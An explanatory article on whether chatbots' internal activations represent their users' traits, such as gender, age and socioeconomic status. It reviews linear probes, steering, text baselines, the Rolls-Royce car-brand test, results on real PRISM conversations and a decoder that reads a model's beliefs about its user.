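# How language models represent their users and users' goals

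## What it means for a language model to represent its user

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. During a conversation, the network's internal state comes to carry information about the user, such as their age group, their gender, or some of what they believe and want. This information is the *user model*. Researchers can read and alter parts of it, but they have a much harder time telling how far it amounts to a concept of a person rather than a trace of the words the user typed.

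In 2023, Fernanda Viégas, a Harvard computer scientist and native Portuguese speaker, was trying out ChatGPT's Portuguese and asked what she should wear to a formal work event. Portuguese usually requires a speaker to choose a gender for the person addressed. ChatGPT chose the masculine and recommended a suit, as Weaver (2025) recounts in *Inside the Black Box*. When Viégas said she was thinking of a dress, ChatGPT agreed and switched to feminine adjectives.

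In *The System Model and the User Model*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) guessed that the network held a "gender" feature for its user, and that mentioning a dress flipped the feature from male to female. They conceded that the switch to feminine adjectives proves little by itself, because a giant Markov chain, which picks each word from a table of which words have followed which, would also switch if dresses and feminine adjectives went together in its training text. At that point they had no specific evidence of a user model in any large system.

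### What the model receives and what it computes

The network receives only a transcript of its conversation with Viégas. The transcript contains every message so far, usually preceded by instructions from the company running the chatbot, and special markers show where each user or assistant turn begins. Anything the company has stored about her from earlier chats is normally added to the same transcript as text. Software splits the transcript into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

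A language model picks up information about the writer because the next word depends in large part on who is writing. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 forum essay, reports that GPT-3.5 identified the writer's gender from about 300 words of a dating profile 86% of the time, compared with about 50% from base rates alone. On sexual orientation, it did worse than the base rates. The essay also speculates that training a network to be a chat assistant gives "the user" a special role, distinct from that of other authors. If so, the role markers matter because they identify whose words are whose.

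Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which the network transforms layer by layer. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. They last only as long as the processing does, unlike the weights, which training has fixed and which are the same for every user, a contrast that *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) puts at the centre of its account of what might represent things in a language model. The residual stream is the running vector at each token. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write its update at layer *l* in a form that simplifies to

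xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + aₗ + fₗ

where aₗ is what the attention block adds, having fetched information from earlier tokens, and fₗ is what a feed-forward block adds, working on the one token alone. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. So if the network works out at the word "dress" that its user is probably a woman, the residual stream is where later layers would find that out.

There are four main ways to study what the stream holds, including linear probes and steering. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns a list of weights θ from many conversations whose users' traits are known. Given a new activation vector x, it outputs the probability σ(θ·x) that the user has a particular trait, where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to read a user's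 age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations. Steering replaces x with x + Nv while the model runs, where v is a chosen direction, such as one that separates women from men, and N is the strength of the push. The researcher then checks whether the reply changes. Both methods rely on networks encoding many features as directions among their activations, which a large body of evidence supports, according to *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026).

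Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. One could run Viégas's conversation once with "dress" and once with "suit", copy the activations at one layer and token from the first run into the second, and see whether the adjectives turn feminine. Finally, dictionary learning starts without labels. It trains a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild activations from a large set of directions while using only a few at a time. Each direction is a learned feature, and the researcher has to infer its meaning from the texts that activate it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats these features only as candidates, which become scientifically useful once a causal check supports their interpretation.

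### Four tests

The word "representation" is used for claims of very different strength. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort its uses across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels: a state may carry information about something, it may carry useful information in a form the system could use, or the system may use that information. Four tests illustrate these distinctions for a trait of a user.

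1. Reading: a researcher can read the trait from the activations.
2. Text baseline: the activations yield the trait more accurately than the words alone do.
3. Intervention: changing the representation changes the model's behaviour.
4. Coherence: the representation is the same across different cues, belongs to the right person, serves many behaviours, and changes with new evidence.

The reading test is easy to pass. If the word "dress" is in the transcript, its vector enters the residual stream, and a probe trained on conversations in which women mention dresses will find it there. A linear probe's success does show that the information is in a convenient format, but Baker and colleagues stress that decoding cannot establish that the system uses the information. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations,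 which need not be causal.

The text baseline needs more care than its name suggests. The network computes its activations from the transcript, so they cannot contain more information about the user than the transcript does. The useful comparison is with what a crude reader would get from the same words, for instance a classifier that only counts short strings of letters or words. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls that crude reader's score the floor, the best score attainable from the full input the ceiling, and the gap between them the headroom. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

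U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If a probe scores at or below the floor, U is zero or negative, and even a high score is no evidence that the network has inferred anything. In the dress example, if the women in the training conversations write about dresses and the men write about ties, a classifier that only counts words will predict gender almost as well as any probe.

One of Garg's own cases shows why a probe's accuracy should be compared with a baseline, and why the choice of labels matters. Othello-GPT is a network trained on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which discs change colour during play. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty was right 74% of the time, but a baseline that assigned each disc to the player who had placed it, ignoring later flips, reached 80%. When researchers labelled the squares "mine" and "theirs" instead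 of black and white, a linear probe reached 99%, against a baseline of 81%. The network did track the board, but in terms of "mine" and "theirs" rather than colour. Likewise, if a probe for a user's gender fails, the network may have no such concept, or it may divide people up differently.

A probe may still fail the intervention test even if it identifies women from conversations that don't mention dresses, where word counts fail. Attention might carry an association directly from the token "dress" to the adjective, bypassing whatever the probe found. Steering along the probe's direction would then leave the grammar unchanged. The requirement that a model use the information has a precedent in philosophy. Harding proposed in 2023 that activations represent something only if the system uses the information they carry about it to perform a given task. *Representation in large language models*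 (2025) objects to tying the definition to a task, because an explanation that holds for only one task explains little. The objection seems right for representations of users, and it is one reason to examine many behaviours when assessing coherence.

A successful steering result shows that a direction can change the model's behaviour, but not that it ordinarily does, because a strong enough push along almost any direction will change the output somehow. Patching is less prone to this problem because the activations it copies come from a real run of the model.

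Say that steering does turn the adjectives feminine. The direction might still stand for something other than the user's gender. It might encode feminine agreement as a matter of grammar, or women's clothing as a topic. The coherence test tries to tell these apart, and for the dress it comes to four checks:

- The same direction should respond when the user thanks the chatbot with *obrigada*, the form a woman uses, and never mentions clothes.
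- It should stay quiet when the user writes that his sister is wearing a dress. Viégas and Wattenberg built a comparison of this sort, described in their 2024 talk *From Victorian trains to chatbots*, by setting a user who owns a Rolls-Royce beside one who has merely heard about a friend of a friend who does.
- Pushing on it should alter more than adjectives: the outfit recommended, for example, or the pronouns in a short biography of the user written in English.
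- It should swing back if the user explains that he is a man and the dress is a costume for a play.

Research on truth shows why these tests are needed. Earlier researchers trained probes to read from a model's activations whether the model represented a sentence as true, and the probes scored above 80% on common facts. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) recalls that accuracy fell to between 40 and 60% when the two researchers added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had learned to detect something that only correlated with truth in the original data. Probes for user traits can fail in the same way, because many topics and turns of phrase correlate with being young, rich or a woman. Herrmann and Levinstein require a belief-like state to be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the model,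 and they treat each requirement as a matter of degree. The four tests for user representations are best treated the same way. For example, if a representation of gender persists when the cue changes but takes a few messages to update after a correction, the delay doesn't prove that it only tracks words.

### The user, the model's picture of the user, and the reply

It is easy to confuse who the user is, who the model takes the user to be, and what the model does about it. Viégas is a woman, but ChatGPT's first replies to her in Portuguese used masculine adjectives and recommended a suit. Portuguese defaults to the masculine when a person's gender is unknown, so the adjectives fit equally well whether the network took her for a man or had no idea of her gender. The suit is somewhat better evidence that it took her for a man, because grammar does not require it. An assumption implied by a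 model's ordinary answers is a *revealed belief*, and it is still only inferred from behaviour.

Researchers usually count a probe as correct when its output matches the user's real trait, rather than the model's picture of the user. If a man writes so convincingly in a woman's voice that the network represents him as a woman, a probe that reads the network's state accurately will output "woman" and be marked wrong. Calling the network itself *mistaken* also requires saying what the internal state is for. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image. The wearer's brain response carries as much information about where things are as anyone else's, so information alone doesn't make it a misrepresentation. The error appears when the wearer reaches for an object and goes the wrong way. Similarly, a state that correlates with a user's gender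 can be wrong about it only if the network uses the state as a guide to gender, and testing that calls for intervening on the state.

A language model can also represent something about its user without that affecting its reply. It might represent that its user is fourteen and still answer as it would answer an adult, either because no later computation uses the age or because the model was trained not to mention it. Unchanged replies are therefore poor evidence that the model has no information about the user.

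### Why alignment proposals depend on the answer

Much thinking about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, assumes that a machine can represent a particular person. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do", a property he named intent alignment in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). An assistant that buys H apples, not knowing that H prefers oranges, still counts as aligned, because it is acting on its best idea of what H wants. An AI can therefore be aligned with H despite having a mistaken model of H. Having no model of H is a bigger problem. Christiano allows that if an assistant cannot recognize H, it may be meaningless to ask whether it is aligned with H, and he considers "what H wants" an even more troublesome notion than "trying". If a network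 held only loose associations, from dresses to feminine adjectives and from technical words to longer answers, training could still make its replies more pleasing, but the network would have no representation of H that could be used to direct it at H's intentions. Coherence is the most directly relevant test here, because an AI that mixes up its overseer with someone the overseer quotes could end up serving the wrong person.

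Researchers disagree about whether such concepts will arise without anyone building them in. John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that people's values concern things in their own picture of the world, such as trees or the happiness of strangers, and that these may correspond to nothing in an AI's picture. Someone may care about the happiness of ghosts, for example. Wentworth is more hopeful about trees, because examining one tree helps to predict the next, so even an alien mind could pick out the pattern. The natural abstraction hypothesis, discussed in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), extends this idea to the claim that very different learners should converge on many of the same concepts. Viégas and Wattenberg also lean this way, citing the readable structures already found in networks against the prediction that AI systems will be "incredibly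 alien" inside. Sharkey and colleagues, by contrast, point to a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic used on clock faces) using Fourier transforms, a method people would not normally use and that researchers understood only in retrospect. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), by someone studying Wentworth's research programme, objects that the programme's worked examples are mostly things like dogs, trees and volumes of gas, and very rarely friendship or loyalty. It also notes Eliezer Yudkowsky's concern that an AI might share no reflective concepts with humans at all. A user's gender or age is probably more like a tree in this respect, since it affects much of the text from which a network learns. What a user means to achieve by a request seems more like loyalty, so finding gender in the activations is weak evidence that intentions are there in any usable form.

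## Probes for a user's traits, and whether they read the person or the words

In 2024 Chen and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, looked for the user model that ChatGPT's Portuguese had only suggested. They studied the chatbot Llama-2-Chat-13B because Meta had released its weights, which let them run the model themselves and record its activations. The model is old and small by present standards, but researchers still copy the method and still disagree about what its results mean.

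### Role-played users

Training a probe for users' traits requires conversations with users whose traits are known, and logs of real chats seldom include that information. Chen and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write about 13,900 conversations in which an invented user had an assigned trait. The traits were age (child, adolescent, adult or older adult), gender (female or male), education (some schooling, high school, or college and beyond) and socioeconomic status (lower, middle or upper).

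The researchers at first included non-binary users but dropped the category because the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers conflated non-binary gender with sexual orientation, according to their project page, *Demo of our TalkTuner system*. The labels they kept could have a similar but less visible problem. The "female" conversations in this dataset were written by a language model prompted to write as a woman, so they reflect how that model portrays women talking to chatbots.

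To train a probe for gender, the researchers appended the start of a reply, "I think the gender of this user is", to each conversation. They ran Llama-2-Chat on the whole text and recorded the residual stream vector x at the last token. Then they fitted a logistic classifier to the vectors from a given layer, with separate weights θₖ for each category k. The classifier predicts the category with the highest σ(θₖ·x). On conversations held back from training, *reading probes* built this way reached an accuracy of 0.98 for age, 0.94 for gender, 0.96 for education and 0.97 for socioeconomic status.

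The appended sentence partly accounts for what the probe finds. The next word should be the trait itself, so predicting it calls for information about gender at the token the probe reads, whether or not the model would have gathered that information while planning the user's dinner party. A reading probe therefore picks up something close to the model's answer to a question, just before the answer appears.

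The group also trained *control probes* without the appended sentence. These use the vector at the end of the user's own last message, where the model is about to respond to whatever the user asked. Their accuracies were a little lower: 0.96 for age, 0.91 for gender, 0.93 for education and 0.95 for socioeconomic status. The name refers to their use in steering, where they worked better than the reading probes. *Demo of our TalkTuner system* plots the two probes for age at the network's 26th layer. Their weight vectors point in different directions, so even the original experiment had no single "age direction". The control probes are more relevant to whether a chatbot represents its user during ordinary conversation, where nobody appends the sentence.

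Both kinds of probe must also choose one of the categories they were trained on. The gender probe outputs "female" or "male" even for a user who has asked only for the square root of 289, and its output then reflects some default. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reused the appended sentence but gave each probe an extra "no information" class, and trained the probes on short introductions by users (882 for gender and 1,282 for age). Such a probe can in principle distinguish a network that represents its user as a man from one that doesn't represent the user's gender, which the masculine adjectives in Viégas's conversation could not do.

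### What the words alone predict

A probe can score too high because it is too powerful or because the data are too easy. The best-known precaution is the control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 to detect probes that are too powerful. The researcher keeps the inputs, replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones, such as a random label for each word in the vocabulary, and trains the same probe again. If the probe does nearly as well on the arbitrary labels, it can learn the task by itself, and its score on the real labels is weak evidence about the network. *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) applied a control task to probes for a text's genre in the open-weight model Mistral-7B, and the probes scored higher on the real genre labels than on the control task.

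Chen and colleagues used linear probes and tested them on unseen conversations, so overly powerful probes are a minor concern. A more serious concern is that the data may have been too easy, which a control task would not reveal. If every role-played grandmother mentions her grandchildren, a probe can identify the grandmothers by that topic, just as it can identify women who write about dresses. Garg notes that probes can score well even on untrained networks with random weights.

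Garg's floor, ceiling and headroom measure how easy the data are. Let T be the property to predict, I everything the network received, and O some simpler description of the input that the researcher declares in advance, such as counts of short phrases. For a property that varies along a scale, the floor and the ceiling are the shares of its variance that O and I can account for:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

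ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Here Var(T | O) is the uncertainty about T that remains once O is known, and E averages it over cases. The gap between the two is again the headroom, and U is the share of the headroom that a probe recovers.

For categorical traits, Garg uses accuracy instead of explained variance. Headroom can disappear because simple wording already reveals T, which raises the floor, or because the input holds little further evidence about T, which lowers the ceiling.

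Word counts are a restricted source only because a simple classifier can learn a limited amount from them using the probe's own training examples. Anything the network adds beyond that comes from its knowledge of language and the world, or from its computation on the current conversation.

Research on truth gives an example of a clear success. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes for truth on sentences comparing the sizes of numbers, then tested them on sentences about Spanish words and their English translations. The probes were right 97% of the time. When Garg put a phrase-counting classifier through the same transfer, it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance, so the probes' U is 0.94. Probes trained on both plain and negated sentences about cities also worked on negated translations, scoring at least 0.96 against a floor of 0.50.

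The role-played conversations leave far less room to show that a probe reads the person rather than the words. Garg trained a classifier on the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released, between 2,900 and 4,500 for each trait. The classifier used no language model, only the frequencies of single words, pairs of words, and runs of two to four characters.

| Trait | Chance | Floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
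|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe lies within the floor's interval. Every control probe falls below the floor itself, although the one for gender is still inside the interval and the one for socioeconomic status is at its edge. Garg sets the ceiling at 1, so for the gender reading probe the sum is

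U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25

or 0.27 before rounding. At face value, the network recovered about a quarter of what the phrase counts missed. But the floor could plausibly be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.94, and across that range U slides from 0.45 down to zero. Garg tested on a fifth of the data, which is between 580 and 900 conversations per trait, so a difference of two points comes to somewhere between 12 and 18 conversations. The ceiling is uncertain too. Some role-played users may have written nothing from which anyone could tell their gender, in which case the true ceiling is below 1 and U is higher, while a cleverer classifier of words would raise the floor and lower U. For these reasons Garg recommends comparing the raw scores and paying little attention to U in this case.

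The word counter uses the whole conversation, whereas a control probe uses one vector at one token, from which the network may have discarded much of the wording. The control probes' position below the floor is therefore weak evidence that the network captures less about its user than a word counter does. Conditional probing, which Hewitt and others introduced in 2021, makes a fairer comparison. It trains one classifier on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the activations, and measures the gain. Garg tried it on Othello-GPT, where the activations added 18 percentage points for the "mine" and "theirs" labels and nothing for black and white, but did not try it on the user traits. That would be a natural next step, because a network could match the word counter's accuracy while getting different conversations right, and only the combined classifier would reveal this.

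Garg also found that a classifier shown only the user's messages did about as well as one shown the chatbot's replies too, so the cues to the user's traits are in what the role-played user writes. Garg then trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's. Its accuracy dropped to 0.88 for age, 0.90 for socioeconomic status and 0.76 for gender, and Garg concludes that part of the cue is the style of the model doing the role-play. That seems right for age and status, where classifiers trained on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations did better, at 0.93 and 0.97. It doesn't seem right for gender, where the classifier trained on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations reached only 0.77. Gender is harder to predict from word counts in those conversations, which leaves a probe more room to outperform the classifier there. The published gender probe's score combines conversations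 from both models, so it doesn't show how well the probe does on Llama-2-Chat's alone.

Garg concludes only that the published accuracies cannot establish whether Llama-2-Chat has a user model, because the role-players wrote their conversations to reflect the trait. Garg adds that a proper test needs data in which the wording does not cue the trait. Taken literally, this requirement is too strict, since a conversation with no cues would leave nothing to infer. A useful test would use conversations from which a careful reader can infer the trait but a program that only counts words cannot.

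Such data exist for sentiment. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that a phrase-counting classifier scored 0.83 at telling positive texts from negative ones, where 0.5 is guessing, while a method using activations scored 0.97. Sarcastic remarks and phrases like "not bad" mean something other than their individual words suggest, and the network's activations evidently reflect this. A comparable case for age might be a twelve-year-old who uses a pensioner's vocabulary to ask about a grandfather's pension for a school project.

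### The car-brand test

Viégas and Wattenberg tested whether a probe for socioeconomic status reads the user or only the words, a choice they described as "a world model or a word model". When a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe outputs "wealthy". That output could reflect what the model has inferred about the user, or only the mention of an expensive car. To separate the two, they ranked car brands by average price, from Kia through Toyota and Honda to Ferrari and Rolls-Royce, and inserted each into two sentences, "I have a Rolls-Royce car" and "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car". They plotted the probe's output against brand price for each sentence and took the result as evidence for an internal user model.

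The test can distinguish the probe from Garg's word counter. A linear classifier of words adds up one weight for each word or short phrase in the message, so replacing "Kia" with "Rolls-Royce" changes the sum by the same amount whoever owns the car. The words "George told me his friend" can shift the whole curve up or down, but they can't make price matter for one owner and not for another, except where the curve is so close to 0 or 1 that σ flattens it. If the probe's output rises with price when the user owns the car but hardly moves when George's friend does, the network must have combined the brand with its owner before the probe read the vector. A classifier that counts words and word pairs can't combine them this way, however well it scores on role-played conversations.

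The test is therefore evidence against the idea that the probe reacts to luxury vocabulary wherever it occurs. But the network might have registered only that an expensive thing appears near the word "I", which is a fact about grammar more than about a person. The two sentences also differ in ways unrelated to ownership. The sentence about George is longer and puts the car inside a report of what someone else said, so the results would look much the same if the effect merely weakened as sentences grew more complicated. A tighter comparison would use sentences such as "I told George about the Rolls-Royce I have" and "I told George about the Rolls-Royce he has".

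Viégas and Wattenberg also ran a harder version with "My dad has a Rolls-Royce car". A father's car isn't the user's property, but it is decent evidence about the user's circumstances, and better evidence if the user is a child. A representation of the user's social position should therefore respond to it, though less strongly than to a car the user owns, while a rule that looked for "I" next to an expensive object would ignore it. None of the versions can show whether the network uses the result when it writes a reply. They also cover only one trait, one type of possession and users who announce what they have, which most people don't do when they ask a chatbot about a holiday or a tax form.

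### Comments by real people

A probe that had learned only stereotypes invented by GPT-3.5 would probably do poorly on text by real people. Chen, Wu and colleagues tested this in *What Kind of User Are You?* (2025), which extended the earlier work to several open-weight chatbots. They trained probes on synthetic conversations and applied them, without further training, to Reddit comments by users who had reported their own gender. The probes identified gender correctly 89.5% of the time. The researchers also deleted single words from a user's message and measured how much the probe's output changed, which identifies the words it depends on. This does not by itself show whether the probe reads the person or only the words, since a human reader's inference would also depend on particular words. In the abstract, Chen and colleagues describe the analysis as delicate because it means reading subtle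 cues "in the face of confounding variables".

The workshop poster that reports the Reddit result gives no text baseline for it. The result needs a baseline like the one Garg computed for truth. This would mean training a classifier on word counts from the same role-played conversations, testing it on the same Reddit comments, and measuring how much its accuracy drops.

The word counter might well do worse than the probes, as one did in a related case. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes probes that flag conversations in which a mistake could have serious consequences. A word-frequency classifier trained on the same synthetic data did significantly worse than the activation probe on separate evaluation datasets. If the same holds for gender, the Reddit transfer is the best evidence from probe readings alone that the network contributes something beyond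 word counts.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Phrases like "my husband" usually indicate the same gender in role-play as on Reddit, so a classifier that only counts words could use them in both settings as easily as a probe could. The 89.5% accuracy is also impressive only if the sample had roughly as many women as men. If four in five users were men, always answering "male" would be right 80% of the time.

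In the 2024 work, Chen and colleagues also tested their probes on 19 people who talked to the chatbot in a study of their dashboard, which showed users what the probes had inferred about them. After six turns, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. The figure is rough because there were so few participants, and it too lacks a baseline. Volunteers for university studies are often adults with some college education, so always guessing "adult" and "college" would do well on such a group.

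### Ordinary conversations with chatbots

Results from much larger collections of real chats are less encouraging. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether language models can infer people's traits from conversations they had with chatbots without setting out to reveal anything. One collection, PRISM, holds 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people in 75 countries. Participants chose what to talk about, but for over half the conversations the organizers asked for something controversial or related to the participant's values. The other, the Community Alignment Dataset, supplied 26,521 English conversations by 1,220 people in India and the United States. In about three quarters of these, the participant started from a question the organizers provided. Participants in both collections reported their own traits.

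The researchers trained linear probes on every layer of two open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the vector at the last token of the conversation. They measured success by macro F1. The F1 score for a group, such as users over 55, combines the share of those users that the probe finds with the share of its "over 55" predictions that are correct. Macro F1 averages the scores over all groups, so a probe cannot score well by ignoring the rare ones. The best scores were about 0.4 with every group included, and about 0.7 when the researchers cut each trait to two groups of equal size. In some of the later layers, the probes beat both random guessing and a baseline that always predicts the most common group, except for education in PRISM with all groups included.

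The majority baseline is easy to beat on macro F1. With two groups of equal size, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 0.67 on one group and zero on the other, for a macro F1 of 0.33, while random guessing would score 0.5. A score of 0.7 is above both but well below the 0.9 or more that Chen and colleagues reported on role-play. The two-group versions also often compared extremes, such as users aged 18 to 24 with users over 55, or native speakers of English with people who did not speak it fluently. The probes did best on English proficiency, which is also the trait that most directly shapes a person's wording.

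Neplenbroek and colleagues then asked a more powerful model, Kimi K2.6, to pick each PRISM user's traits from a list. Kimi beat the majority baseline on two of seven traits, gender (58.6% against 49.8%) and English proficiency (70.4% against 58.9%). On education it was right 33.0% of the time, while always naming the most common level would have been right 59.7% of the time. It leaned towards the common groups and never picked 55 or older for any user. The probes on Gemma and Llama beat the majority baseline on nearly every trait, but this doesn't show that those models' activations hold more than Kimi can report, because the two comparisons used different metrics as well as different models. The researchers scored Kimi with micro F1, which here amounts to plain accuracy, and a constant answer is much harder to beat on that measure than on the one used for the probes.

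The probes may do so much worse on real chats because the models have no stable representation of these traits, and the thick stereotypes in role-played conversations had made it look as if they did. Or the chats may contain little evidence. A person asking for directions to a gallery in Florence may give no sign of their age, and then no reader could recover it. Garg would call this a lower ceiling, and gives an example from networks trained to combine the results of simulated studies. When the data changed, the probe's score for the quantity of interest fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of the headroom that the probe recovered hardly changed, going from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower score was not a sign that the representation had decayed. Without an estimate of how well a good reader could do on the PRISM conversations, the low scores there could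 reflect either a poor user model or uninformative users. Kimi's results suggest that the ceiling is low for most traits, although the researchers had turned off its step-by-step reasoning and gave it no option to say that it could not tell.

Reading only the last token may also have made the probes less accurate. *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (Soni, Chitale and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of summarizing a writer from a network's activations to predict lasting tendencies such as empathy and distress. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, predictions from the last token correlated with people's own reports at 0.32 on average, compared with 0.53 for predictions from the average over all tokens. If modern chat models also spread information about a user over many tokens, a probe at the last token would miss some of it. The sentence that Chen and colleagues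 appended may have helped their reading probes by leading the network to combine this information.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also left out a word-based classifier as a baseline, comparing their probes only with constant and random answers. People's choice of topic reveals a good deal about them. In PRISM, younger users more often asked about looking for work, and women more often talked about managing relationships, so a probe that detected only the topic would beat both baselines on age and gender. The Community Alignment conversations are a better test because the organizers assigned most of the opening questions at random, so the topic could reveal little about the person. The probes beat the baselines there too, which suggests that they picked up something other than topic, perhaps a person's way of writing. However, each participant supplied about 22 conversations on average. Unless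 all of a person's conversations fall on the same side of the split between training and testing, a probe can score better by recognizing that individual's habits, without detecting anything about age or gender in general.

Topic also explained more of the models' behavior than demographic group did. The researchers appended questions to the conversations, including what salary to ask for in a job offer, and compared the answers. Where the recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the most distant groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Individual conversations could move the recommendation by as much as $20,000. The researchers also sorted pairs of PRISM users by whether they shared a topic and a demographic group. When two users had different topics, Gemma's recommendations to them differed by an average of $1,677 if they belonged to the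 same group and $1,681 if they did not. When they had the same topic, the average difference was $1,483 within a group and $1,508 across groups.

A chatbot can thus treat groups of people differently without inferring who belongs to which. Conversations about looking for work led to lower salary recommendations, and younger users have more of those conversations, so younger users received slightly lower figures on average even if the network did not represent their age. A sceptic about user models would predict roughly this. But when Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to their statistical model of the answers, the influence of demographic traits shrank by only about 15%. Some of the remaining influence may still be due to topic, since PRISM's 22 topic categories are broad and leave 30% of the conversations unsorted.

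## Extracting what the model itself believes about its user

Neplenbroek and colleagues scored their probes on the PRISM conversations against the traits that participants had reported. Two research groups instead train their tools to predict what the model believes about its user, whether or not it is true, because that belief would shape the model's replies.

A researcher can infer what a model believes about its user from the model's answers to ordinary questions, which gives a *revealed belief*, or ask the model directly in a multiple-choice question, which gives an *elicited belief*. A survey of users can't supply labels for these beliefs.

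### Where to renew a driving licence

Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce used a chatbot's ordinary answers to study what it assumes about its user (*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, 2025). If a user mentions Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing and later asks where to renew a driving licence, a chatbot that recommends the Kanda renewal centre in Tokyo has assumed that the user lives in Japan. The same assumption should affect its other answers, such as which currency it converts into dollars.

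To turn such replies into a probability, the researchers append a follow-up question to the conversation and sample several replies. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads each exchange and answers a multiple-choice question about whether the assistant was assuming a particular country, with "none of the above" among the options. The researchers repeat the question with the options shuffled. For N replies and m orderings of the options, the revealed belief in a value *a*, such as Japan, is the average

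p(a) = (1/Nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(a)

where pᵢⱼ(a) is the probability that GPT-4.1-mini gives to *a* for reply i and ordering j. If one reply names the Kanda centre and scores 0.95 for Japan, while another asks which country the user lives in and scores 0.05, the revealed belief in Japan is 0.5.

A model may also assume things without any cue. It may well describe American procedures when someone who has revealed nothing about themselves asks about licences. Choi and colleagues therefore compute a baseline by asking the model the same follow-up question with no information about the user. They count a belief as matching the intended trait only if that trait has the highest probability and exceeds its baseline by more than 0.01. The margin is small, so a cue that pointed to the United States could pass even if it barely changed the model's answers.

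They used this procedure to build a training set called SynthSys. It covers 80 attributes, from gender to how often the user exercises, each with 3 to 20 possible values. Language models wrote instructions that reveal a value, such as "The user is a mother of 2 children", and user messages whose best answer depends on that value. In one example, the chatbot is told that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat per day.

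The researchers kept an example only if the revealed belief matched the intended value. They kept 78,964 of 399,232 candidates for Llama-3.1-8B, or about one in five, and about one in four for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. So even when the instructions revealed a relevant fact about the user, GPT-4.1-mini usually could not recover it from the reply. Some of these failures must be due to poor questions or to the judge. Still, the decoder learned only from cases in which the belief was clear from the reply, and a high score on similar cases is little evidence of how well it would do on the rest.

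### A decoder that answers questions

A linear probe needs separate training for every trait. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) proposed a more flexible method, LatentQA, which fine-tunes a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Oracles* that models trained this way improve as their training data become more varied.

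Choi and colleagues made their decoder from a copy of the Llama model it was going to read. Its input is a row of question marks, one for each token of the user's message, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" While the decoder processes the question marks, the researchers overwrite its activations at those positions with the ones they recorded from Llama. One version takes Llama's residual stream at layer 15 and writes it into the decoder's layer 0. Another copies every layer into the corresponding layer. Training adjusts a small set of added weights to maximise

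E[log p(answer | question marks, question, h)]

where h stands for the recorded activations.

The recordings cover the user's message but not the instructions before it. In the exercise example, the message about calories doesn't mention how often the user exercises. If the decoder outputs "monthly", attention must have carried that information from the instructions to the tokens of the message. Attention may have carried a conclusion about the user, or only a trace of the instructions' wording.

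Choi and colleagues also withheld six attributes from training, including gender and age group, so a decoder trained on questions about attributes such as exercise or hobbies had to answer questions about gender too. They judged the decoder by two criteria. *Consistency* is how often its answer matches the revealed belief. *Control* is how often the model's own replies change to a new value after the researchers alter the activations until the decoder reports that value. These criteria correspond to the reading and intervention tests, except that a reading now counts as correct if it matches the model's behaviour.

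### What it recovered from real conversations

For PRISM, the researchers needed follow-up requests that would reveal what Llama believed about its user without pushing it towards an answer. Asking for a third-person story about the user didn't work, because the main character was almost always a woman. Asking for a hypothetical Wikipedia biography box about the user and a hypothetical obituary worked for gender with Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers kept the conversations in which both gave the same gender, whether or not it was the participant's own. They found no suitable requests for other traits or for the 70B model, so the results on revealed beliefs in real conversations cover only gender in Llama-3.1-8B.

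The decoder identified the participant's real gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking Llama directly. It matched Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on participants' real genders did.

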